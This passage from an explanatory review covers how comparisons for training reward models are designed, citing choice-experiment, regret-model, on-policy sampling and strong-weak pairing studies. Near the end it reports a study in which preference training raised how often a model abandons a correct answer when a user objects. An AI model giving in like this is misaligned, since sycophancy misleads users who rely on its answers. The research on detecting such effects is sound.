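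They first fitted the multinomial logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to a choice among several options and gives every respondent the same weights. With this model, the choice of design made little difference with the full sample, but differences appeared as the sample got smaller.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose one design gives 0.19 units of information about a weight per answer, as the firm's source pairs do, and another gives 30% less. With 100 answers, the standard errors are 0.23 and 0.28. With 5,120 answers, they are 0.032 and 0.039, so both designs are precise enough for most purposes.

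Burgess and her co-authors also fitted four models that let preferences vary between people. All four predicted choices better than the shared-weights model, including choices not used for fitting. So the shared-weights model was wrong, yet at the full sample size its results do not seem to have depended much on the design. This is likely because such designs usually balance the levels of every attribute, so the four designs probably covered similar attribute levels. The result is reassuring for someone choosing among balanced designs, but it is not evidence about a design that includes only extreme levels.

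The designs also differed more under the models with more parameters. The choice of comparisons therefore matters more for a developer who plans to fit a flexible reward model, or separate weights for different users, than for one who fits a few shared weights.

### Questions that change the answers

The Fisher information for a design assumes that people are equally sensitive to reward differences in every question. Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, tested whether efficient questions make people answer less consistently. They ran 44 experiments on two product categories, varying the number of attributes and how much the options differed on them. People's answers became less consistent as the statistical efficiency of the design increased, whatever the number of attributes. The effect remained statistically significant when the researchers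 allowed for differences in taste.

The probable cause is that efficient pairs differ in many attributes, like the opposite flats in the earlier example, so each answer requires more trade-offs. The experiments varied the attributes of the options, not how close in value people found them, so they do not separate the effect of near-ties from that of complicated questions.

An efficient design can lose its whole advantage if respondents answer its questions less consistently. In theory, the firm's D-optimal mix of source pairs and trade-off pairs (an extra source against 200 extra words) needed half as many answers as comparing sources and length separately. But if readers are only half as sensitive to reward differences in the trade-off pairs, the two designs are about equally informative.

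Dominant options, which are at least as good as every alternative on every attribute, have the opposite effect on noise. *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) calculates how often a dominant option occurs when every combination of attribute levels is equally likely. The table gives the results for attributes with three levels.

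| Number of attributes | Questions with a dominant option, two options | Questions with a dominant option, three options |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 77.8% | 99.2% |
| Three | 55.6% | 89.3% |
| Four | 38.3% | 72.9% |

A random design with few attributes consists largely of questions with an obvious answer, because one option dominates. A dominant option is less of a waste when people rank a list, since they still have to order the other options.

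Questions with obvious answers can also bias the weights. Bliemer and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly that estimated people's sensitivity separately for each question. Sensitivity was much higher for the question with a dominant option than for the others. If a model assumes the same sensitivity for every question, fitting those nearly unanimous answers changes the weights instead.

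Suppose half of the firm's questions are trade-off pairs, in which 57% of readers choose the longer answer. In the other half, one answer has an extra source and is also 100 words shorter. The Bradley-Terry model with the true weights predicts that 82% of readers will choose the shorter answer, but suppose 99% do because it is better in both respects. The fitted weights are then 3.16 for a source and −1.44 for a hundred words, while the true weights are 1.10 and −0.41. The fitted model predicts that 96% of readers prefer an extra source at equal length, when only 75% do.

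More seriously, the ratio of the weights changes. A source is worth 271 words, but its value in the fitted model is 220, so the model gives the wrong ranking whenever an extra source adds 250 words. Lower sensitivity on difficult questions causes the same kind of error. In the D-optimal design with half the usual sensitivity on trade-off pairs, the fitted value of a source is 230 words. Both estimates moved towards 200 words, the only trade-off the firm asked about, because the answers make one source for 200 words look closer to an even exchange than it is.

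The firm could reduce this error by asking about trade-offs of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Lower sensitivity pulls all the answers towards 50%, but it does not change the length at which readers switch from one answer to the other. The reason for spreading out the questions here differs from those in the theory of space-filling designs, because the reward is linear and only the noise varies.

Bliemer and colleagues propose removing dominant options when designing the survey, or letting the model's sensitivity depend on how close one option comes to dominating the rest. They tested the second remedy on eight designs of a route-choice survey, using simulated and real answers, and found that it corrected for the differences in noise without deleting any questions. Both remedies require knowing whether people prefer more or less of each attribute, as with the simulated journeys.

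Some researchers include a question with an obvious answer to check that people are paying attention. A 2004 Danish survey on travel time discarded every answer from anyone who failed such a check. Bliemer and colleagues suggest putting the question near the end, since people who see it early may stop taking the survey seriously.

### Summed reward or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, told people what the reward was, so the researchers could test the choice rule separately from the reward. People learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move on an ordinary road cost $1. Other squares had a brick surface, a coin or a roadblock. After practising, people compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long.

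The usual rule in this field adds up the rewards along each path and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two sums. Knox and colleagues proposed using regret, the amount by which a path falls short of the best possible driving. If every move has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that a perfect driver would collect from that square onwards. A path with lower regret is more likely to win.

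Suppose two vans start from the same square, and one moves two squares towards the destination while the other moves two squares away. Both paths cost $2, so the summed-reward rule predicts that people will be split evenly. The first path has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because moving away costs $2 and returning to the start costs another $2. If regret is measured in dollars and not rescaled, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of people prefer the first path.

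The researchers collected 1,812 answers from 50 people, after removing those who did not understand the task. They measured each rule's loss, the average negative log-likelihood of the answers, after rescaling the rewards to give that rule its best fit. The loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also took the end of a path into account. Regret therefore described the answers better, but not very precisely: it gave the actual answer a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward. Part of the loss was unavoidable, since people could also answer that two paths were equally good.

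The two rules also need different comparisons. With the first batch of answers, the reward fitted under the summed-reward rule led to worse driving than choosing moves at random. Knox and colleagues then collected a second batch solely to improve results under this rule.

The problem was that most of the comparisons could not reveal a constant added to the reward of every move. Suppose the fitted model adds $2, so that each ordinary move earns $1 instead of costing $1. The best plan is then to drive around forever without arriving. If both paths have three moves, the mistake adds $6 to both sums, and the predicted choices stay the same. If one of them instead reaches the destination after two moves, the mistake adds only $4 to its sum, so people's answers can expose it. Under the regret rule, even pairs of equal length are informative, because the extra $2 changes which moves are best.

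With both batches included, the difference between the rules was much smaller. Training sets of about 180 answers or more led to near-optimal driving under either rule, though the regret rule nearly always gave slightly higher rewards. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often. The regret rule therefore needed fewer answers, but the summed-reward rule worked only when the missing pairs were included.

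The distinction matters less for most chatbots today, because people judge one answer at a time instead of part of a longer sequence. It would matter if people compared unfinished conversations, where one assistant has asked a useful question and the other has given a quick but incomplete answer.

### Changing how people answer

Instead of improving the choice rule, a developer can try to make people follow the rule that the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the van and three kinds of intervention:

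- The screen displayed the summed reward or the regret of each path.
- People learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it, with feedback. In one version, they then answered questions about a different task, flying a spaceship, with different rewards.
- Only the wording of the question changed. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The version for summed reward asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the version for regret asked which reflected better decision-making.

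The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended rule, for people with and without the intervention.

| Intervention | Summed reward, without | Summed reward, with | Regret, without | Regret, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, different task | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
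| Wording only | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Without any intervention, regret matched people's answers better than summed reward did in every experiment, which supports the earlier result. Displaying the quantity had the largest effect overall. But displaying it requires knowing the reward the developer wants to learn, so this result only shows that people can change how they answer.

Training is more practical, and it had a large effect on the same task. However, the trained groups also saw a different question. The group trained on summed reward had to say which path had the highest score so far. The experiment therefore partly measured whether people could do the calculation they were asked to do.

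Changing only the wording raised agreement with summed reward by a statistically significant 10.4 percentage points but did not raise agreement with regret. The paper's summary table lists a small improvement in accuracy for regret, but the detailed figures show a fall of 1.2 points.

In a further experiment, the van could enter tunnels that led to random places. The question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, but not significantly. Another question, which asked which path people would prefer to start with, was meant to make them judge a path by its rewards and by where the van ended up, including good or bad luck. Agreement with that rule rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which was also not significant, but the question significantly shifted people towards regret when measured by the likelihood of their answers. Developers who reword a question should therefore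 test the effect of the new wording.

Except in the first intervention, each group had only nine or ten people. Each person gave up to 50 answers, but the significance tests treated the answers as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main wording experiment, mostly to ensure that the rest understood the task. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 in the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

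Fatigue may explain why training for regret did not carry over to the spaceship. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who learned the regret rule rated the difficulty of concentrating at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those who learned the summed-reward rule. They also felt less able to calculate the quantity. Another possible reason, according to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, is that people already followed regret fairly closely without training, so there was less to gain.

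#### When better answers do not give a better reward

The interventions usually improved the fitted reward, judged by how often it led to near-optimal driving. The exception was training people to use summed reward on the same task. Their answers matched that rule much more often, but the reward fitted to those answers did worse than one fitted to untrained people's answers.

The comparison set again contained too few pairs in which one van reached the destination early. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, with answers generated from the summed-reward rule, near-optimal driving became more common for every group. The generated answers had no human errors, so the test overstates what 50 human answers would achieve, but it does support the shortage of such pairs as the explanation. Even if people are persuaded to follow the assumed rule, the set must still include the comparisons needed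 to infer the reward under that rule.

Raters trained to follow a rule may also give answers that reflect the rule instead of their own judgment. People trained to choose by summed reward rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, while those trained to choose by regret rated theirs at 6.3. In these experiments, the researchers had told everyone the correct reward, so they could check whether training helped to recover it. A chatbot developer doesn't know the correct reward and can't make this check. If raters follow an instruction they disagree with, their answers may be consistent but not measure what the developer wants to know.

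Interfaces can also collect more detail about each judgment. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six interfaces with 360 people who judged text summaries and colour adjustments to images. They recommend showing several options at once and letting people indicate how far apart the options are in the ranking. These distances could help distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. However, they warn that longer lists add to the workload and may make judgments less reliable.

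### How people simplify the attributes

People may also simplify the attributes before weighing them. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, study choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They cite interviews in which some people treated the number of dependents as a yes-or-no question, so a patient with four children had no advantage over a patient with one. Others counted how many attributes favoured each patient and ignored the size of the differences.

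Cousins and colleagues use a model with two stages. An editing rule first transforms each attribute, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or making each extra unit count for less. The rule for one attribute can depend on the values of others. A second rule, such as Bradley-Terry, then combines the edited attributes into a choice. They fit the editing rules separately for each person, since people simplify in different ways. On kidney decisions, the models predicted at least as well as earlier ones and were easier to interpret.

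The benefit depends on which comparisons people make. Suppose having one or more dependents adds 1 to a patient's reward, but the fitted model gives a fixed weight to each dependent. If people only compare patients with no dependents to patients with four, the fitted weight is 0.25. The model then predicts that 56% of people will choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with none, but 73% will. It also predicts that 68% will choose a patient with four dependents over a patient with one, but people are split evenly. A two-stage model could represent the threshold, but could not locate the threshold from comparisons between zero and four dependents alone.

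Counting attributes causes a deeper problem, because it can make one person's choices circular. Suppose patient A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three attributes, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 3, 1 and 2. Someone who counts attributes chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. No reward function can reproduce all three choices. If the buyer asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal. If the buyer asks only about the first two pairs, C ranks first and the buyer can't tell from the answers that the choices are circular. Circular choices don't require the disagreement between people that produced misleading rankings in the earlier examples.

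A patient profile lists its attributes, so researchers can estimate an editing rule for each one. The qualities of a chatbot's answer aren't listed, so a reader has to notice them. To apply the same approach to text, a developer would have to replace the embedding with a list of qualities such as correctness, length and tone, and the list may omit some of what readers respond to.

### Finding a missing term

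When the designer cannot guess what the model lacks, a large and varied set of comparisons may reveal it. In *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) looked for missing terms using a subset of the data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The full public dataset contains about 40 million decisions.

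Noise makes it unreliable to fit a simple model and look for its flaws in the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from the answers. Suppose there are 10,000 dilemmas with 100 answers each. Even if the model is exactly right, the answers to about 27 dilemmas will by chance differ from its predictions by more than three standard errors, which is 15 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. Someone who looked only at the largest errors could mistake these chance differences for flaws in the model.

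Agrawal and his co-authors instead trained a flexible machine-learning model on the same data and looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed from the simple model's. A flexible model combines evidence from similar dilemmas, so much of the noise averages out. Where the predictions differ greatly, the simple model has probably missed a pattern. The researchers can then add a term for that pattern, refit the simple model and repeat the search. The "regret" in their title is this gap between the two models' predictions, not the regret of a path.

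The simple model improved when the researchers added moral principles about differences between the two groups in a dilemma, such as age or sex. Using the method, they also found three other effects, which they confirmed independently. One, which they called the age of responsibility, was an interaction between a person's age and whether they were crossing the road legally. To find such an interaction, the comparisons must include both children and adults, crossing both legally and illegally. If every child had crossed legally, the flexible model would have had no evidence about how people judge children who crossed illegally.

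Few developers could afford this much data, but the method does not require millions of answers if the missing term is large. A developer could fit a linear reward and a neural network to the same comparisons and inspect the pairs on which they disagree. This would work poorly if an algorithm had chosen the comparisons for the linear reward, because the network would have little evidence about other pairs.

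Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach to gambles in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected online choices for roughly 10,000 pairs of gambles, many more than earlier experiments had used. They then trained neural networks, each constrained to follow a different theory of choice, from expected utility to theories with very few restrictions. With enough data, the most accurate networks were those in which the value of a gamble could depend on the alternative next to it. The simulated gamblers in the active-selection study distorted probabilities but still valued each gamble separately. A reward model cannot represent this dependence on the alternative, because it gives an option the same score whatever it is compared with.

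Cousins and colleagues object that this kind of analysis tests how well theories fit but gives no way to learn how a particular individual decides. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) criticise the data itself in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. They compared the online choices with choices from a laboratory study and found that the online choices were consistently too close to 50:50 when one gamble was clearly better. They then added a model of noisy decisions to a neural network trained on the laboratory data. The combined model predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them.

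Some of what the flexible networks learned from the online data may therefore be respondents' carelessness rather than a better theory of choice. Pairs in which one gamble was clearly better showed this, because on other pairs an answer near 50:50 could mean that people liked both options equally. A design that drops every obvious question to save money would also drop this evidence. Determining whether the noise came from the task or from the people required a second group answering similar questions under different conditions, since more gambles from the same online respondents would not have settled it.

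## What documented training recipes do

Closed developers rarely publish how they choose comparisons. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models is also unknown. The most detailed recent recipes come from open projects, which mostly replace the human annotator with a language model or a fixed rule. These developers did not set out to test robustness, so most claims about the errors their designs might hide are inferred from theory. The main exceptions come from two 2026 studies of pairing strong models with weak ones.

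### Ranking several answers

InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers for each prompt. According to *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026), these answers came from different checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The original paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), lists 33,207 training prompts for the reward model. At 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, the total is about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

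In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. Shuffling the pairs therefore made the network train on each answer up to eight times in one pass through the data. This explains the overfitting that led the developers to keep each ranking's pairs together.

The procedure in effect picks prompts at random, then compares every possible pair among a few sampled answers. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts, so they probably resembled real use. The pairs include both near-ties and obvious choices, but no answer that every checkpoint was unlikely to write. For example, if all the checkpoints state their claims with the same confidence, the rankings cannot show whether readers would value an admission of doubt, and the reward model's score for an answer containing one is a guess.

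Asking only for the best answer in a list is riskier than asking for a full ranking. Suppose a list contains three near-identical careful answers and one flashy one, and 60% of people prefer careful answers. If those people split equally among the three, each careful answer gets 20% of the votes and the flashy one gets 40%, so a model fitted to these choices gives the flashy answer the highest reward. If people instead rank all four answers and the rankings are split into pairs, each careful answer beats the flashy one 60% of the time, and the fitted model correctly ranks the careful answers higher.

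A similar reversal occurred in *RLHF and IIA* (2023), where GPT-4 simulated the annotators' choices. The reward model correctly favoured GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's when each choice was between two answers, but favoured GPT-3.5's when each choice was among four.

### Sampling from the current model

OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked people to pick the best of four answers, which all came from a single model and were often similar. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

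Sampling from the model being trained is called on-policy sampling, because a model that chooses actions or answers is usually called a "policy". Lambert calls it an important assumption in collecting preference data, but says the need for it is "not well documented". Developers use "on-policy" loosely for answers from the current family of models. They also collect data in rounds, with vendors delivering weekly batches. Llama 2's developers collected theirs in 14 stages.

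*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why repeated collection can help. Suppose the firm's chatbot cites a source in 1% of its answers, while the best policy, which maximises J, would cite one in 50%. The firm can learn the value of a source only from pairs in which one answer has a source and the other does not, and only about 2% of random pairs from the chatbot are like this. If the first batch is large enough to show that readers like sources, training might raise the share of sourced answers to 20%. Then 32% of the pairs in the second batch would have exactly one sourced answer, about 16 times the share in the first.

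Kim and colleagues measure this with a coverage number, C. It is the smallest number such that, for every combination of features, the variance among the best policy's answers is at most C times the variance among the current model's answers. In the example, C falls from 25 to 1.6. The squared error after a batch of n comparisons is roughly proportional to C/n, so as the model improves and C falls, new comparisons of its answers train a more accurate model. The first batch must be larger than a threshold that grows with the initial C, or the improvement may never start.

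Suppose the developer wants the weights to be within ε of the truth and knows at the start only that they are within R of it. In the worst case, a fixed dataset from the starting model needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. Repeated collection needs on the order of R²/ε² or C ln(R/ε), whichever is larger. If C = 100, R = 3 and ε = 0.1, then ignoring constants and other factors, the fixed dataset needs 10,000 comparisons and repeated collection needs 900.

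The proof assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the language model can represent the best policy. If it can't, Kim and colleagues expect an additional error term. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of answer that the best policy would write. If that policy cited sources 99% of the time, only about 2% of its pairs would compare an answer that cites sources with one that doesn't, as at the start. As the policy changes, the covered answers change with it, and new batches no longer test the kinds of answer it has stopped writing.

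When the reward model has the wrong form, this movement can help. In the example with answer lengths, a straight line fitted to short answers slopes upwards, so training makes the answers longer. Once their average length passes the peak at 0.6, a line fitted only to the latest batch slopes downwards, and training makes them shorter again. With small training steps, a series of wrong reward models can keep the chatbot near the best length. But none of them describes the peak, so each is reliable only near the answers it was fitted to. Pooling equal numbers of comparisons from short and long answers would again produce a line that favours the longest answers.

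Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed G-optimal design. They prove that two rounds are then enough, with no dependence on C. The fixed half would still include answers the current model no longer writes. But the method requires a separate design for every prompt, and they do not test it in their experiments.

The experiments compare plain on-policy sampling with a fixed dataset, using a reward model as the judge. The general chat test trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and measured how often its answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, after adjusting for length. Three rounds of new answers gave a win rate of 45.4%, compared with 41.3% for three passes through a fixed dataset. After one round the rate was 39.8%, so the advantage came from repeating the collection. Each round of new answers also needs new labels, and unlike the budget-matched test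 of PILAF, this comparison does not show how much each label contributed.

### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Tülu 3, an open training recipe, builds comparisons from 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scores answers from several models, and the developers pair the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost of this scoring at about $10,000 and proposes a way to avoid it. In its method, one model writes every preferred answer and a smaller, weaker model writes every rejected one, so the labels are fixed in advance and nobody compares the answers.

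*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes the method at scale. For the reasoning version, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Training Olmo to imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse, but training on the contrast between the two models' answers improved 11 of 17 benchmark scores for the 7B model. The developers filtered only the preferred answers, reasoning that a mistake in a rejected answer could make the contrast more useful. They didn't have a judge compare answers from a pool of models for this version because few open reasoning models were available. For the non-reasoning version, they combined strong-weak pairs with judged pairs and report that the benefits were complementary.

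This design compares answers from two particular models, and the strong model's answer always counts as better than the weak model's. It includes no pairs in which both answers come from the strong model. The reward model therefore learns to reward any habit that distinguishes the strong model, whether or not readers like it, as in the earlier example with bulleted lists.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well such a habit predicts the label. If the strong model shows it in a share p of its answers and the weak model in a share q, a classifier that sees nothing else picks the preferred answer with accuracy

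1/2 + |p − q|/2.

The accuracy is 65% for the bulleted lists, where the shares are a half and a fifth. More prompts don't reduce this bias. It can be large within mathematics and within coding even if the biases in the two subjects cancel out over the whole dataset.

The researchers kept the prompts from an existing dataset and generated new answers using one pair of models at a time. With Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the preferred answer was longer in 82% of answer pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. On mathematics problems, formatting alone perfectly separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones for one pair of models.

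Training OLMo 2 1B on the original comparisons raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Unlike the single-pair versions, the original data used both many models and a judge. To isolate the effect of model variety, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models without a judge and ranked the models by their benchmark results.

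| Model trained | Change in average score, single pairs | Change in average score, nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55% | +1.45% |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82% | +2.00% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15% | +0.54% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14% | +0.06% |

Variety helped three of the four models, but the gains were well below those from the judged data. The comparison is still imperfect because ranking by benchmark replaced ranking by size, and three of the ranking benchmarks were also in the final evaluation.

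The second study, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), found a more serious error. It tested how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after training on the full set of comparisons, and to 35% after training on the strong-weak pairs alone. Training on those same pairs with every label reversed lowered the rate to 0.6%.

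The strong model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the weak one. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates predicted the trained model's rate well. When the researchers replaced the answers in Tülu 3's comparisons with answers from a strong and a weak model to the same prompts, the rate more than doubled during training, whereas it had fallen slightly with the original answers.

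Finding the problem required a test on conversations outside the comparison set. Reading the comparisons would not have revealed it, because only 11 of about 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact, and none rewarded giving in. Filtering out the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce the rate. The judged pairs caused less than half as much of the increase, so mixing the sources reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

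### Keeping only pairs with a clear margin

Margin filtering discards comparisons in which neither answer is clearly better. Strong-weak pairing tries to build in a clear difference in quality from the start. Pairing the best-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one does this less strictly. With four answers, it can use only the three of six possible pairs that include the best one. Developers could also filter by the strength of each preference. Anthropic's early interface recorded this strength on an eight-point scale, although, as Lambert notes, training reduced each rating to a binary choice.

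Suppose the firm asks four readers about each pair and keeps only unanimous verdicts. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and everyone shares one reward, this filter multiplies every fitted reward difference by four. The weight on a source rises from 1.10 to 4.39, and the weight on a hundred words falls from −0.41 to −1.62. The ranking stays the same, but the predicted probabilities are far too extreme.

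Filtering also changes which comparisons remain. The firm would keep 45% of the pairs in which one answer has an extra source and is 100 words shorter, but only 14% of those in which the answer with the extra source is 200 words longer. Pairs of the first kind provide little evidence of how many words a source is worth, so an error in that value becomes harder to detect.

The filter also makes disagreement harder to see. In the group split over chilli, four random people are unanimous about a hot dish and a mild one only 12.5% of the time, compared with 60% if everyone loved chilli. The filter therefore removes most of the evidence that people do not share one reward, and every verdict it keeps looks like a consensus. The firm has already paid for the discarded judgments, so it can at least use them to test the fitted reward.
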